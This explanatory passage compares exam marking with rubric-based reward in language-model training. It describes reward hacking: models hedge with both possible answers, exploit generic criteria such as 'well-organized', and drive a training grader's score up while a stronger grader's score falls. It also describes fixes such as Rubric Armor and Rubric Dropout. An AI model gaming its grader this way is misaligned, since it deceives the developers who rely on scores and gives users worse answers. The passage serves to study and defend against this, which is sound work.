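A single criterion against contradictions is a weak deterrent to shotgun answers when a rubric checks many facts. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sampled had about 26 criteria each. Suppose one of 26 equally weighted criteria forbids internal contradictions, and a model has no reliable answer for ten of the others. If its response includes both possibilities for each of the ten, it earns ten points and loses one. Under an exam board's contradiction rule, it would earn none of the ten.

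To apply the exam rule, the developer would add a condition to each criterion, so that "states that blood vessels widen" becomes "states that blood vessels widen, and nowhere says that they narrow". For each criterion, the grader would then need to search the whole response for a contradiction. It would also have to accept correct conditional answers, such as "vessels widen in heat and narrow in cold". None of the training experiments described here used such a condition throughout a rubric. The SimpleQA rule applies to short answers to questions with a single correct answer, where a conflict is much easier to see.

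### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

Many prompts don't say how many answers the user wants. Someone who asks for ways to save electricity may be happy with three suggestions or with ten, so a grader can't tell which ones are surplus. Developers could write a number into training prompts, but the model might then learn restraint only when a prompt contains a number. Graders can penalize errors and contradictions whether or not the prompt gives a number.

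OCR marks surplus essays on the assumption that writing them has already taken time from the others, but a model can write another paragraph without shortening the first. A developer can penalize length instead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for every model it trained on rubric scores, deducting reward for responses above 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Models trained on the ordinary sum wrote responses averaging 11,700 characters, so most of these were probably too short for the deduction to apply.

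If a reward is clipped at zero, further errors don't lower it once a response's total is zero or negative, so the model has no incentive to avoid them. On a difficult prompt, one serious error can bring the total that low. An exam question with a minimum score of zero has the same weakness, but only within that question, whereas clipping the reward affects the whole response. If every response to a prompt scores zero, GRPO also has no reward differences to learn from. The unclipped sum avoids both problems.

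A model in training also finds gaps in marking rules that few exam candidates would. A candidate sits an exam once or twice and usually sees the mark scheme only afterwards, if at all. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model wrote about a million graded responses, 16 to each prompt in each of five passes through the data. It never saw the rubrics, but any habit that earned extra credit became more common. A flaw that one candidate in ten thousand might exploit by luck can therefore affect every response the model writes.

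Generic criteria make this worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that criteria such as "well-organized" recur in many rubrics, so a model that learns a shortcut for meeting such a criterion can earn credit for it in every rubric where it appears. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had both the training grader and a stronger one mark its answers to a separate set of difficult questions. The score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training grader kept rising to 72%.

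### Revising rubrics and revising mark schemes

When AQA's senior examiners add to a mark scheme after reading scripts, the candidates have already written their answers and can't adapt to the additions. Examiners can also mark every script to the same standard.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues revise rubrics before training, using made-up responses. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A third rewrites the rubric so that the response loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the new version keeps the valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. For the answer that put Paris in Asia, the revision added the missing factual check.

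The revised rubrics identified the better response in 77.1% of pairs where one was known to be better, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing responses, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to include a defect. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came mostly from better wording.

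Models trained on the revised rubrics improved too. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' responses, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on the original rubrics and 24.3% after training on the revised ones. These figures are adjusted for length, so longer responses alone don't explain the gain.

Unlike real scripts, invented responses contain only the faults that the attacking model generates. A developer who revised the rubric during training could use the faults that actually appear. But by then the model has already learned from the old rubric, and it will adapt to the new one, which may have gaps of its own. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step. A developer could also use their method for measuring exploitation to find the responses to read first, which are those that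 the training grader credits and stronger graders unanimously reject.

The method in *Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random selection of its criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them being rewarded. All responses to the same prompt face the same selection, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Scores still declined from their peak, though by less. Because random selection adds no new criteria, an error that the rubric doesn't name still goes unpenalized.
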